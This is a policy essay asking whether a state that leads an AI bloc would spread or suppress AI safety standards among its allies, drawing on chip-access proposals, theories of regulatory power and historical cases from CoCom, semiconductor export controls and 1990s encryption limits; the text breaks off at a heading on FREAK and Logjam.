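# Would an AI Bloc Led by One Dominant State Spread or Suppress Safety Standards Among Its Members?

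## The question, the terms and what theory predicts

The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and a few of its allies control the supply. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that can build the machines that print the finest circuits. According to *Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Most of the leading AI developers and the largest cloud companies are American too. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership with allied countries on AI and its supply chains.

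A state that leads an AI bloc can push its allies toward stricter or looser AI regulation. It might sell chips only to countries that test dangerous models before release, and so spread safety rules to governments that would never have written any. Or it might press its allies to drop rules that burden its own companies. Even without pressure, an ally may decide that strict rules would put it at too great a disadvantage if the leading state leaves its own industry unregulated. Both outcomes require allies to depend heavily on the leading state, so proof that the United States is powerful is not enough to predict which will occur.

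### Two plans to spread safety rules through chips

Two proposals from 2024 set out the hopeful view most fully. O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, modelled his on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the benefits of nuclear energy while containing its dangers. His plan addresses only the risk of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

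Members would begin by regulating frontier AI at home. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The agreement would cover only models that had such capabilities, with rules on whether and how anyone could deploy them. Governments would find the developers by watching who buys the most computing power. Members that profit most from AI would then share the gains with the others, for instance through cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models, partly to compensate them for the burden of regulating. Finally, members would keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models (the numbers that make up a trained system) away from outsiders who might undercut the rules.

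A central organisation would write the standards and each member would put them into its own law. O'Keefe suggested checking compliance through inspections by the organisation, members' reviews of one another, and the intelligence and law enforcement of the strongest members. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and, with it, the loss of frontier hardware and software.

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar design, starting with national laws that apply only above a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A company planning a larger training run would have to notify its government, and might later have to show in advance that the run was acceptably safe. It would also have to secure its systems against theft, accept audits of its data centres and submit the model to independent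 tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise the national rules and monitor them.

The leverage comes from what Belfield called a Secure Chips Agreement. Under Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without IAEA safeguards. Belfield would apply the same rule to large quantities of the best AI chips. Participating states would first register each chip, then trace who holds it, then require security features in the hardware, such as a way to verify its location. Only then would they refuse to sell to states that the new agency had not found compliant. The threat should be effective because chips age quickly, so a country that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years at most. As an optional last step, the United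 States and its allies would pool their frontier training in one public-private partnership.

Belfield listed the costs himself. Countries shut out of the market would smuggle chips or try to make their own. Large importers without a frontier AI law, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent a division between states that are allowed the technology and states that are not. China could see the arrangement as hostile, although he pointed out that it would offer China a way to regain access to the chips, which existing American export controls do not.

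Neither plan gives the leading state a reason to want strict rules. Both assume that it will. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that frontier AI regulation was government policy in the United States, and one of his main examples was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. O'Keefe was more guarded. He conceded that his plan works best if members regulate "rigorously and in good faith", and that governments may be tempted to go easy on their national champions, which he listed among the open questions. This problem may be manageable for most members, because the others can cut them off. But the United States supplies much of what an expelled member would lose, so expulsion would be a weaker threat against it.

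The supply chain gives other members some leverage over the United States. TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so their governments could in principle withhold chips and machines if the United States neglected safety. O'Keefe wanted procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", though he did not design any. Taiwan seems unlikely to use such a check, because it relies on American military support.

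A government that can refuse chips to countries without a testing law can also refuse them to countries that have one, so it can use the same power to spread safety standards or to suppress them.

### Safety standards, access rules and the problem of coincidence

A *leading state*, or hegemon, is one whose market, technology or military protection its allies cannot easily replace. A *bloc* is a group of states that cooperate on a technology under one leading state, by treaty or looser agreement.

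Writers on AI policy often conflate two kinds of rule that circulate in such a bloc. A *safety standard* is a requirement on how people build, test or run a technology so that it does not cause harm, such as a law that obliges developers to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An *access rule* governs who may obtain the technology, and the usual example is an export control. A ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China, for instance, does not restrict what a buyer in Tokyo or Berlin trains with them. A bloc could therefore be very good at spreading access rules while its safety standards weaken. Some requirements have features of both. Security around model weights concerns how a developer runs its systems, but O'Keefe placed it under nonproliferation because its purpose is to stop others from obtaining the weights.

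*Conditional access* combines the two. A state supplies a market, technology or service only to countries that accept certain rules. The Secure Chips Agreement would use conditional access to promote a safety standard. The condition could equally be that a country joins an export control or does not interfere with American companies.

The leading state *exports* a standard when it causes members to adopt one they would not otherwise have adopted. It *suppresses* a standard when it causes members to drop, delay, weaken or never adopt it. Causation is hard to establish because allies read the same research, hear from the same companies and react to the same accidents, so their laws would often move together even if none of them led.

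Suppose an allied government shelves a bill on AI testing two weeks after the leading state threatens it with tariffs. The timing fits suppression, whereas shelving the bill before the threat would be strong evidence against it. But timing is weak evidence by itself, since governments also act on threats they merely expect. Ministers' stated reasons are useful but not fully reliable, because a government may hide that it gave way, or blame a foreign power for a retreat it wanted anyway. The government's earlier plans are usually the most informative evidence. The case for suppression is strong if the government had published a draft and set a date for the vote, then went silent after the pressure began. If the bill had already lost its majority, the threat probably changed nothing. The same checks apply to the export of standards, where the strongest evidence would be that a country had no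 plan for a rule until the leading state made one a condition of trade.

Suppression is hardest to detect when members avoid drafting a law because they know how the leading state would respond. There is then no bill to withdraw and no date to compare, so any count of visible retreats will understate suppression.

An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. These and other institutes have formed an international network. Institutes *converge* when they work together to reach common methods or requirements and each keeps its own judgement. An institute *defers* when it accepts the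 leading state's tests or decisions in place of its own, and *diverges* when it keeps or adopts methods, requirements or verdicts that differ from the leading state's. Convergence and deference can look identical from outside because in both cases two institutes publish the same result, but only under convergence could the junior institute have published a different one.

### Simmons: who gains by copying, and who suffers if they do not

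Political scientists were arguing about dominant regulators well before AI. Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, studied how financial rules spread from the United States, and to a lesser extent Britain, in the 1980s and 1990s. At the time, about 85 percent of the world's foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar, and American shares made up nearly half the value of the world's stock markets. Simmons called the United States "hegemonic", meaning that it would lose more by changing its own rule than by trying to change everybody else's.

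Simmons therefore took the American rule as given, a product of domestic politics, and asked whether other regulators gain by copying the dominant centre and whether they harm it if they refuse. Economists call a harm that one party's conduct imposes on another a negative externality. The answers to the two questions combine into four situations, and she tested each against one area of finance.

| Do others gain by copying? | Does refusal harm the centre? | What Simmons expected | Her case |
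| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Markets spread the rule, and an international body offers technical help | Bank capital |
| No | Yes | The centre applies political pressure, often through a body that monitors and punishes | Money laundering |
| Yes | No | Markets spread the rule with little help from any body | Accounting for share offerings |
| No | No | The rule hardly spreads | Information sharing among securities regulators |

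A dominant state may be able to spread its standards without threatening anyone, as the United States did with accounting. The American securities regulator required any company listed on an American exchange to report under American accounting rules. When Daimler-Benz, the German carmaker, recalculated its 1993 results to list in New York, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Foreign companies kept listing in the United States anyway because they wanted American investors, and this spread the use of American accounting rules.

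The securities regulators fit the theory less well. Simmons expected little to happen, yet by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements and similar arrangements on record. She explained that she had probably underestimated how much foreign refusals to share evidence of fraud hurt the United States. The theory is weak here because the size of such a harm is hard to predict, as she admitted, and an analyst who infers it from the pressure that follows will never find the theory wrong.

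Simmons said that she dealt "only indirectly" with whether rules get stricter or laxer. She did argue against a general race to the bottom, in which governments undercut one another to attract business. A centre as large as the United States has no need to join such a race, so it acts as an anchor for the rest. This is reassuring only if the centre prefers strict rules. Her framework covers deregulation as well as new rules, and a dominant centre that prefers lax rules has equally little reason to change them.

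The theory predicts that if the United States has lax AI standards, an ally will adopt lax standards too, without any pressure, where strict ones would drive away investment or delay new products. The ally will keep strict standards where they benefit it, perhaps because customers or voters value them. The United States will pressure the ally to loosen those standards only if they hurt American interests. It would probably fight a law that requires American developers to open their models to foreign inspectors, but ignore one that governs how the ally's own police use AI. If the United States has strict standards, it will probably put pressure on allies whose lax standards endanger it, and the result should resemble the campaign against money laundering.

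### Drezner: whether the great powers agree

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) identifies two centres of regulatory power, where Simmons identified one. In his summary for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner argues that this power comes from the size of a government's domestic market, and that the governments with enough market power were the United States and the European Union. Effective global rules follow when those two agree, but not when they disagree, whatever smaller states and campaigners may want.

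Agreement depends largely on adjustment costs, meaning the difficulty of changing existing rules. These are highest in industries that are old or cannot move, as with land, labour and consumer products, because people who cannot leave a trade fight hardest over its rules. AI is hard to place on this scale. The industry is young and mobile, with few old rules to undo, which should make agreement easier. But AI also touches speech and privacy, where Drezner found that agreeing on internet rules became much harder.

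Four outcomes are possible, depending on whether the two powers agree and where the other states stand. *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007), a review for the Internet Governance Project by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, sets them out in a way that matches Drezner's own account. If the two powers agree and the rest of the world does not strongly object, the outcome is *harmonized* standards, as with the technical running of the internet. If they agree but the rest resists, they move to a smaller forum and write *club* standards there. Drezner's example is financial regulation after the crises of the 1990s. If they disagree and each has a cluster of allies, *rival* standards appear. If they disagree and the other states are scattered, governments sign *sham* standards, which Kal Raustiala described in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) as rules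 "so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect". Mueller criticized the book's treatment of the internet but conceded that one of its examples, the right to free expression in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is a sham standard.

The rival case bears most directly on AI. The United States dominated the production of genetically modified crops and wanted permissive rules, while the European Union wanted strict ones and kept tightening them. Neither got the other to change its rules, and the rest of the world split between them. So in Drezner's theory, leading in the production of a technology does not give a state control over its regulation if the other side has a large market and is willing to go without the technology. The theory is less useful for judging whether Europe could go without advanced AI chips as it went without modified maize.

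Drezner also described how a great power can bypass an international forum that blocks its aims. In 2001 developing countries won a declaration at the World Trade Organization that let them relax drug patents to protect public health. The United States responded with bilateral trade agreements that set stricter patent terms than the global treaty did. Drezner wrote in Cato Unbound that by 2007 the exception had shrunk to something Washington and Brussels could accept. A leading state could use the same method on AI laws by negotiating with its allies one at a time.

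Ann Florini, replying in Cato Unbound (2007), thought Drezner "badly overstates his case" in leaving companies, civil society groups and smaller states so little influence. The objection has some force for AI, where a handful of companies build the systems governments are trying to regulate. Drezner would presumably answer that the companies influence policy through the governments they lobby.

The two theories make different predictions about Europe. In Simmons's framework, the European Union is one more jurisdiction facing a dominant centre, so American pressure should move it whenever its rules hurt the United States enough. In Drezner's, it is a great power that can refuse indefinitely, and smaller allies will align with whichever market they need more. Drezner also allows for a third outcome besides export and suppression, in which the bloc signs principles on AI safety and its members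 change nothing at home.

### A leader and an ally

A small game shows how the leading state's preferences matter. It follows Stephen Krasner (1991), who argued in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* that states negotiating over broadcasting, satellites and radio frequencies mostly fought over which of several mutually beneficial arrangements to choose, rather than struggling to find one. These arrangements lay on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no party can do better without another doing worse. Krasner attributed the outcome to the states' interests and relative power.

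In this example, a leader and an ally can each regulate AI laxly or strictly. Both dislike having different rules, because companies must then build for two systems. The leader would prefer both to be lax, while the ally would prefer both to be strict. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and each cell lists the leader's first.

| | Ally lax | Ally strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader lax** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
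| **Leader strict** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

The leader chooses first. If it chooses lax standards, the ally gets 2 by following and 1 by staying strict, so it follows. If the leader chooses strict standards, the ally gets 4 by following and 1 by being lax, so it also follows. The leader can foresee both responses, and it gets 4 from laxity and 2 from strictness, so it chooses laxity and both end up lax. If the ally would have been strict without the leader, the leader has suppressed the ally's standards without threatening anyone.

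The outcome depends heavily on who commits first. If the ally moves before the leader, with the same payoffs, it will choose strict rules. The leader then gets 2 for matching them and 1 for differing, so it matches them.

Now suppose that the leader moves first again, but the ally has come to value strictness for its own sake, perhaps after a serious accident. Being strict alone is now worth 3 to the ally. If the leader goes lax, the ally stays strict, because it would get only 2 by going lax too, and the leader gets 1. If the leader goes strict, the ally does the same and the leader gets 2. The leader therefore chooses to be strict. An ally with enough conviction can thus raise the stronger state's standards, even if its only power over that state is its willingness to differ.

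The leader can undo this by threatening to withhold chips or market access if the ally's rules differ from its own. Suppose that access is worth 1.5 to the ally. Being strict alone now yields 3 minus 1.5, or 1.5, while following the leader into laxity still yields 2. The ally therefore gives way, both are lax again, and the leader gets its 4. The threat works only if the access is worth more than 1 to the ally, the gap between 3 and 2. If it were worth 0.8, the ally would get 2.2 from being strict alone and would stay strict.

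The ally must also believe the threat. Cutting off a customer costs the leader sales, so once the ally has passed its strict law, the leader may prefer to accept it and keep selling. The ally will find the threat easier to believe if the leader has carried out such threats before or has written the condition into law.

If the two sides' preferences are swapped, the result reverses. The leader now wants strict rules, and withholding access worth 1.5 is enough to make the ally adopt them, even if the ally has come to prefer lax ones. O'Keefe and Belfield designed their schemes for this case. In both cases the ally follows if the leader has enough power, so the leader's preference determines whether the ally's rules become stricter or laxer.

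When the threat works, the leader never carries it out. The ally keeps receiving chips, and the only evidence of the threat may be a draft law that the ally abandoned.

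## Export controls: machine tools, chips and encryption

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict what their companies could sell to communist countries. CoCom controlled access to technology rather than setting safety standards, but its history provides evidence of how allies respond when a leading state wants them to copy its rules on advanced technology. American limits on encryption exports came out of the same system, and they did affect safety by making foreign users' data easier to steal.

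### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no founding treaty, and perhaps no written agreement of any kind. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, thought the founders had probably made a gentlemen's agreement. Members had no legal duty to obey the committee's decisions. They kept its work secret because scrutiny by voters might have forced some European governments to leave.

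The members kept three lists. One covered weapons and another covered nuclear materials and reactors, and neither caused much argument. The third covered industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these without the committee's permission. They could sell others up to a fixed quantity, and the rest freely as long as they reported each sale and monitored how the buyer used the goods.

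Every CoCom decision had to be unanimous. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception, and the members considered these requests every week and approved nearly all of them. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. Yet American companies were also the heaviest users of exceptions, with 2,178 of the 4,423 approved between 1971 and 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that this was because computers appeared often on the embargo list and American firms were frequently the only suppliers. Under the unanimity rule, the United States could veto its allies' sales but could not add items to the common list if any ally refused.

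The United States therefore kept a longer list of its own. It also claimed authority over American goods after they left the country. A French firm that wanted to resell an American product abroad might have to apply to the Commerce Department, just as an American firm would. French officials complained that the department could hold up their companies' exports while American competitors went ahead. West German officials were more bothered by the inconsistency of American decisions. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac export a computer to the Soviet Union, then changed his mind in April 1979. The contract eventually went to a French firm.

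Congress had also passed the Battle Act of 1951, which required the United States to stop aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. No country ever lost aid under the act. The president could continue aid by declaring that a cut would damage American security, and if CoCom had approved the sale as an exception, he could cite that approval as his grounds. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat of losing aid had worked so well that no country needed punishing, or whether American officials had avoided confrontation.

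### Where the allies followed and where they refused

Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who has studied CoCom since the 1980s, found that the Truman administration wanted to damage the whole Soviet economy. Most of the allies wanted to embargo only goods with a direct military use. They needed trade with Eastern Europe for their recovery, and exposed countries such as Norway and Denmark worried about provoking the Soviet Union.

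American officials made little progress until the Korean War began in June 1950. After that the embargo list grew quickly, from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later. The war had frightened the allies, and some of this growth would probably have happened without American pressure, so CoCom's early success is weaker evidence of American influence than it looks. The Office of Technology Assessment believed that the leverage from American aid had created CoCom and held it together in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. But Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, found that the Commerce and Defense departments had suggested coercing the allies in early 1950, and that the State Department had opposed this and prevailed.

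The lists shrank again after the fighting in Korea stopped. Britain pressed for shorter ones in the winter of 1953–54, and by August 1954 the members had cut them nearly in half. These are the numbers of items that Mastanduno took from American government records:

| List | Before the 1954 review | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embargoed | 270 | 167 |
| Limited by quantity | 80 | 23 |
| Under surveillance | 124 | 62 |
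| Total | 474 | 252 |

In return for the shorter lists, the allies tacitly agreed to enforce them better. Still, the United States had wanted longer lists, and the allies loosened the rules while the Battle Act was in force and while they still depended on American money. In 1954, American aid to Western Europe was still larger than the region's trade with the East ($2.9 billion against $2.0 billion). American officials reported that they had brought their own list roughly into line with CoCom's. But in a later essay, *The United States Defiant*, Mastanduno (1991) judged that American controls had stayed close to their Korean War level through the allied cuts of 1954, 1957 and 1958.

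The dispute over China went further. During the Korean War the members had restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. The United States wanted to keep this "China differential", but Britain and Japan wanted to end it. In April 1957 the United States offered to accept easier controls on China if the allies tightened those on the Soviet bloc in Europe, according to *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, a press report in the archive Papers Past. The talks failed. On 22 May a British minister told the House of Commons that "we are not going to fritter about with this problem", according to *Trade with China*, another report in Papers Past. Eight days later the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc, according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates. The differential was gone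 by the end of the year. The United States kept its own total ban on trade with China but did not punish Britain.

So the strongest member could not hold its closest ally to a rule the ally thought pointless. Britain still stayed in CoCom and kept embargoing the goods it agreed were dangerous. The allies had their own reasons to keep the committee going. Japanese officials, for example, could cite the CoCom list when China asked to buy something they preferred not to sell.

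### The pipeline and the propellers

The United States made its broadest claim over foreign sales in 1982. Western European companies were helping to build a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their European subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences, even where they had already signed contracts.

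The allies were furious. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest friends abroad, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the British noticed that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and deliver. The United States imposed penalties on some of those companies, then lifted the sanctions in November. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) rightly treats the episode as a warning about extraterritorial controls, meaning controls on what foreign companies do outside the United States. The threat failed even though the United States carried it out, probably because several large allies defied it together and the United States was visibly exempting its own farmers.

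Quieter pressure worked better. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded CoCom's members to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s it went to suppliers one at a time, using access to American technology as its main leverage. Mastanduno lists Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Spain and Australia among the countries that tightened their controls, and Spain and Australia later joined CoCom. Conditional access thus spread an access rule to countries that had been outside the system. It also cost American companies business, because foreign manufacturers began to avoid American parts that came with licensing trouble.

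The best-known breach of CoCom's rules led to similar pressure on two members. In 1980 Soviet buyers wanted machines that could cut very smooth propellers, which make submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine, part of the Japanese electronics group, sought the $17 million contract. It worked with Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, to disguise four large milling machines as less advanced models, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment in breach of the rules.

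American investigators uncovered the sale in 1987, and members of Congress proposed mandatory sanctions against both companies. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions and pressed the Japanese and Norwegian governments to improve enforcement instead. Japan promised to increase its export-control staff from 40 to 80 (Los Angeles Times, 1987). A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for parts and software they had sent later, because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. Norway also strengthened its laws. Despite these steps, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years in 1988.

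The order of events suggests that American pressure caused much of this. However, Japan had accepted the CoCom list decades earlier, so the pressure only changed how seriously Japan enforced an existing rule. Japan also had its own reasons to fear Soviet submarines it could not track.

The affair illustrates the case for the controls. The White House argued in September 1987 that the West and Japan relied on better weapons for their security (Reagan Library 1987), and a few machine tools had just made some of those weapons less useful. It is harder to say how much CoCom helped overall. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That drop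 shows that the controls leaked badly, and it suggests that stopping more of the leaks would have helped a good deal. Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy held the country back more than the controls did, because its factories were so bad at using the technology they obtained.

### Chipmaking tools

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has forty-two members, including Russia. They share a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whether to allow a sale, and none can veto another's exports. The United States therefore had no body like CoCom to work through when it decided to stop China from making advanced chips.

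On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment and software for making them. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Much of the equipment comes from other countries, chiefly from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. But if the Netherlands and Japan had allowed sales of all other equipment, their companies could have taken the business that American ones had just lost.

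Japan and the Netherlands followed within a year. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch began requiring licences for ASML's next most advanced machines in September. Neither government named China as the target. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress", and that there were "hammers in the background".

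The United States relied mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. Under this rule, it can require a licence for an item made entirely abroad if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Whether the foreign seller needs a licence also depends on where the item is going and who will use it. The rule gives the United States great reach in the chip industry, because almost every chip factory in the world uses some American tools or design software.

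Under a related rule, a foreign product normally comes under American export law only if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter. In October 2023 the United States lowered that share to zero for certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. This brought two older ASML models under American control if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained the right to decide on exports of both models by introducing its own licence requirement, a control that the United States wanted.

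In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to many more kinds of foreign equipment, but it exempted Dutch and Japanese suppliers, at least at first, because their governments had pledged similar controls. A country could avoid the American rule by writing its own version, which makes this a very clear case of exporting an access rule.

The allies did not do everything Washington asked. Japan resisted extending the controls to chemicals, an important export. The Dutch government declined to intervene when Washington objected to ASML filling Chinese orders for less advanced machines. South Korea passed no law of its own, though its companies cut some exports to comply with American rules. Because each government moved at its own pace, Chinese companies had months to stockpile equipment before the Dutch and Japanese rules came into force.

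Even so, the United States got more from its allies than it had in the 1957 dispute over China. Lind and Mastanduno give good reasons to have expected less. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about a tenth of the CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States probably got more this time because it could withhold tools that modern chip factories cannot easily run without. In 1957, Britain could manage without American approval. Having to win over only a handful of governments and companies also helped.

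Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the controls achieve their purpose. They point to reports of $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips during the first months of Trump's second term, and to advanced chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made with older equipment. They think scarcity may even have pushed Chinese companies to innovate faster. But SMIC's chips trailed the best from Taiwan, and a smaller share of them worked. One expert estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of the weaker chips Nvidia then sold in China to match 1,000 of Nvidia's best. A control that makes a rival spend more and wait longer can be worth having, particularly if the rival would use the chips for weapons.

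The United States has been less consistent about its own exports. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. By August it had reversed this, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Allied companies have come under closer supervision. Until 31 December 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had open-ended permission to send American equipment to their factories in China. Since then they have needed annual licences. The United States behaved similarly in CoCom, where it was the strictest member but also asked for the most exceptions.

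The controls have also spread beyond equipment. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which President Trump dropped in May 2025, would have rationed chips by country, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models. But the Dutch and Japanese rules do not require anyone to test an AI model or run one safely. American pressure on the tool makers has spread restrictions on access without changing allied safety standards.

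### Encryption: what a 40-bit key protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, its main users were armies and diplomats, and until the end of 1996 American law classed most of it as a munition. By then, ordinary companies needed it to take payments online and protect their email. The government let American companies sell strong encryption at home but restricted what they could sell abroad, so they made weaker "export-grade" versions of their products.

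A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values. From 1992 American companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys. An attacker who cannot find a flaw in the encryption method can still try every key. The table shows how long that takes a computer that tests a billion keys a second. On average, the attacker will find the right key in half that time.

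| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |

Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key is 2<sup>88</sup> times as strong as a 40-bit one. Computers in the 1990s were slower than the one in the table, but 40 bits was weak even then. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

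A second limit applied to public-key encryption, which lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key over an open line. The usual system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes more work. In RSA the large number is public, and whoever finds its primes can work out the private key. Exported products could use numbers of at most 512 bits, or about 155 digits. A number of that size is much less secure than its length suggests when compared with a 40-bit key, because known factoring methods are vastly quicker than trying every possibility. A team led from CWI, a Dutch research institute, factored a 512-bit number of this kind in August 1999.

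Allied governments used American software whose encryption was easier for the US government to break than for anyone else. Lotus Notes, an American program for email and shared documents, used 64-bit keys in its international edition from 1996. To get permission to export it, Lotus encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the US National Security Agency (NSA) could recover them, and attached them to each message. This left the NSA with only 40 bits to guess, which made the encryption about 17 million times easier for it to break. Swedish newspapers reported in 1997 that members of parliament and tax officials in Sweden were using the program, apparently without knowing about the arrangement.

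Most allied countries had no law requiring weak encryption, although France restricted encryption heavily for its own reasons. An American access rule still left allied citizens less well protected because they used American software, and no allied parliament had voted on the rule. A count of the laws that allies had dropped or weakened would have missed this suppression.

The controls were meant to protect the NSA's ability to read foreign communications, which it does to warn of attacks and follow weapons programmes. Strong encryption in every office and terrorist cell would make that much harder. Outsiders cannot measure what the controls achieved, because the successes are secret. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, was better informed than most assessments, because thirteen of the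 sixteen committee members had security clearances and received classified briefings. It concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually rather than abolishing them, starting by making 56-bit products freely exportable.

The argument for the export limits grew weaker as other countries' products improved. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A foreign government or a careful criminal could buy one of these, so the people still using 40-bit keys were mostly those who had never thought about their encryption.

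### Key escrow and the allies' refusal

The Clinton administration wanted a compromise, called *key escrow*, in which people could use strong encryption but the authorities could get the keys. Its first attempt, in 1993, was the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip had a unique key that the government would split into two halves and store at two separate agencies. Police with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves and combine them. Use of the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it.

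The administration then tried making escrow a condition of export. From January 1997 a company could sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if it promised to develop a system for recovering keys. Defenders saw key recovery as a safety measure because it would help the police catch dangerous people. Critics replied that a store of everybody's keys would be a prime target for thieves and spies. Hal Abelson and other prominent cryptographers made that argument in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), and added that nobody knew how to run such a system securely on the scale proposed.

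Escrow would have worked poorly if only Americans used it, so the administration sought allied support. David Aaron, the American ambassador to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, became a special envoy for cryptography in 1996. He did not win that support at the OECD. Under the OECD's guidelines of March 1997, national policies "may allow lawful access" to encrypted data or keys, but any such policy should respect the other principles, including privacy and users' freedom to choose their encryption. A government could comply whether it adopted escrow or rejected it. The guidelines were close to what Drezner called a sham standard, which countries sign because they disagree.

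Aaron had more success with the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 1998 its members agreed to control exports of encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, or 64 bits for mass-market products. Until then the arrangement had exempted mass-market software, and many members had not controlled it, so the agreement extended an access rule that the United States had wanted. But the members also lifted controls on everything below the limits, and they gave no special treatment to products with key escrow.

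Germany showed how little the Wassenaar Arrangement bound its members. In June 1999 its government announced that it would not restrict the use or sale of encryption at home and would encourage people to use strong products. It stayed within Wassenaar and kept its export licensing, which it could apply as generously as it liked. The same year, Britain dropped a plan to make companies that offered encryption services keep copies of their customers' keys if they wanted a government licence. France raised its own limit on key length to 128 bits.

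In January 2000 the United States also relaxed its controls, allowing American companies to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review. At the end of that year Wassenaar's members removed the 64-bit limit on mass-market products. Allied resistance was only part of the reason for the American change. American software companies had lobbied hard against losing sales to foreign rivals, and in 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech. The United States had spread part of an access rule for about two years. But it had failed to make escrow an international norm, which the administration cared about more, and by 2000 no major ally required it.

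### FREAK and Logjam

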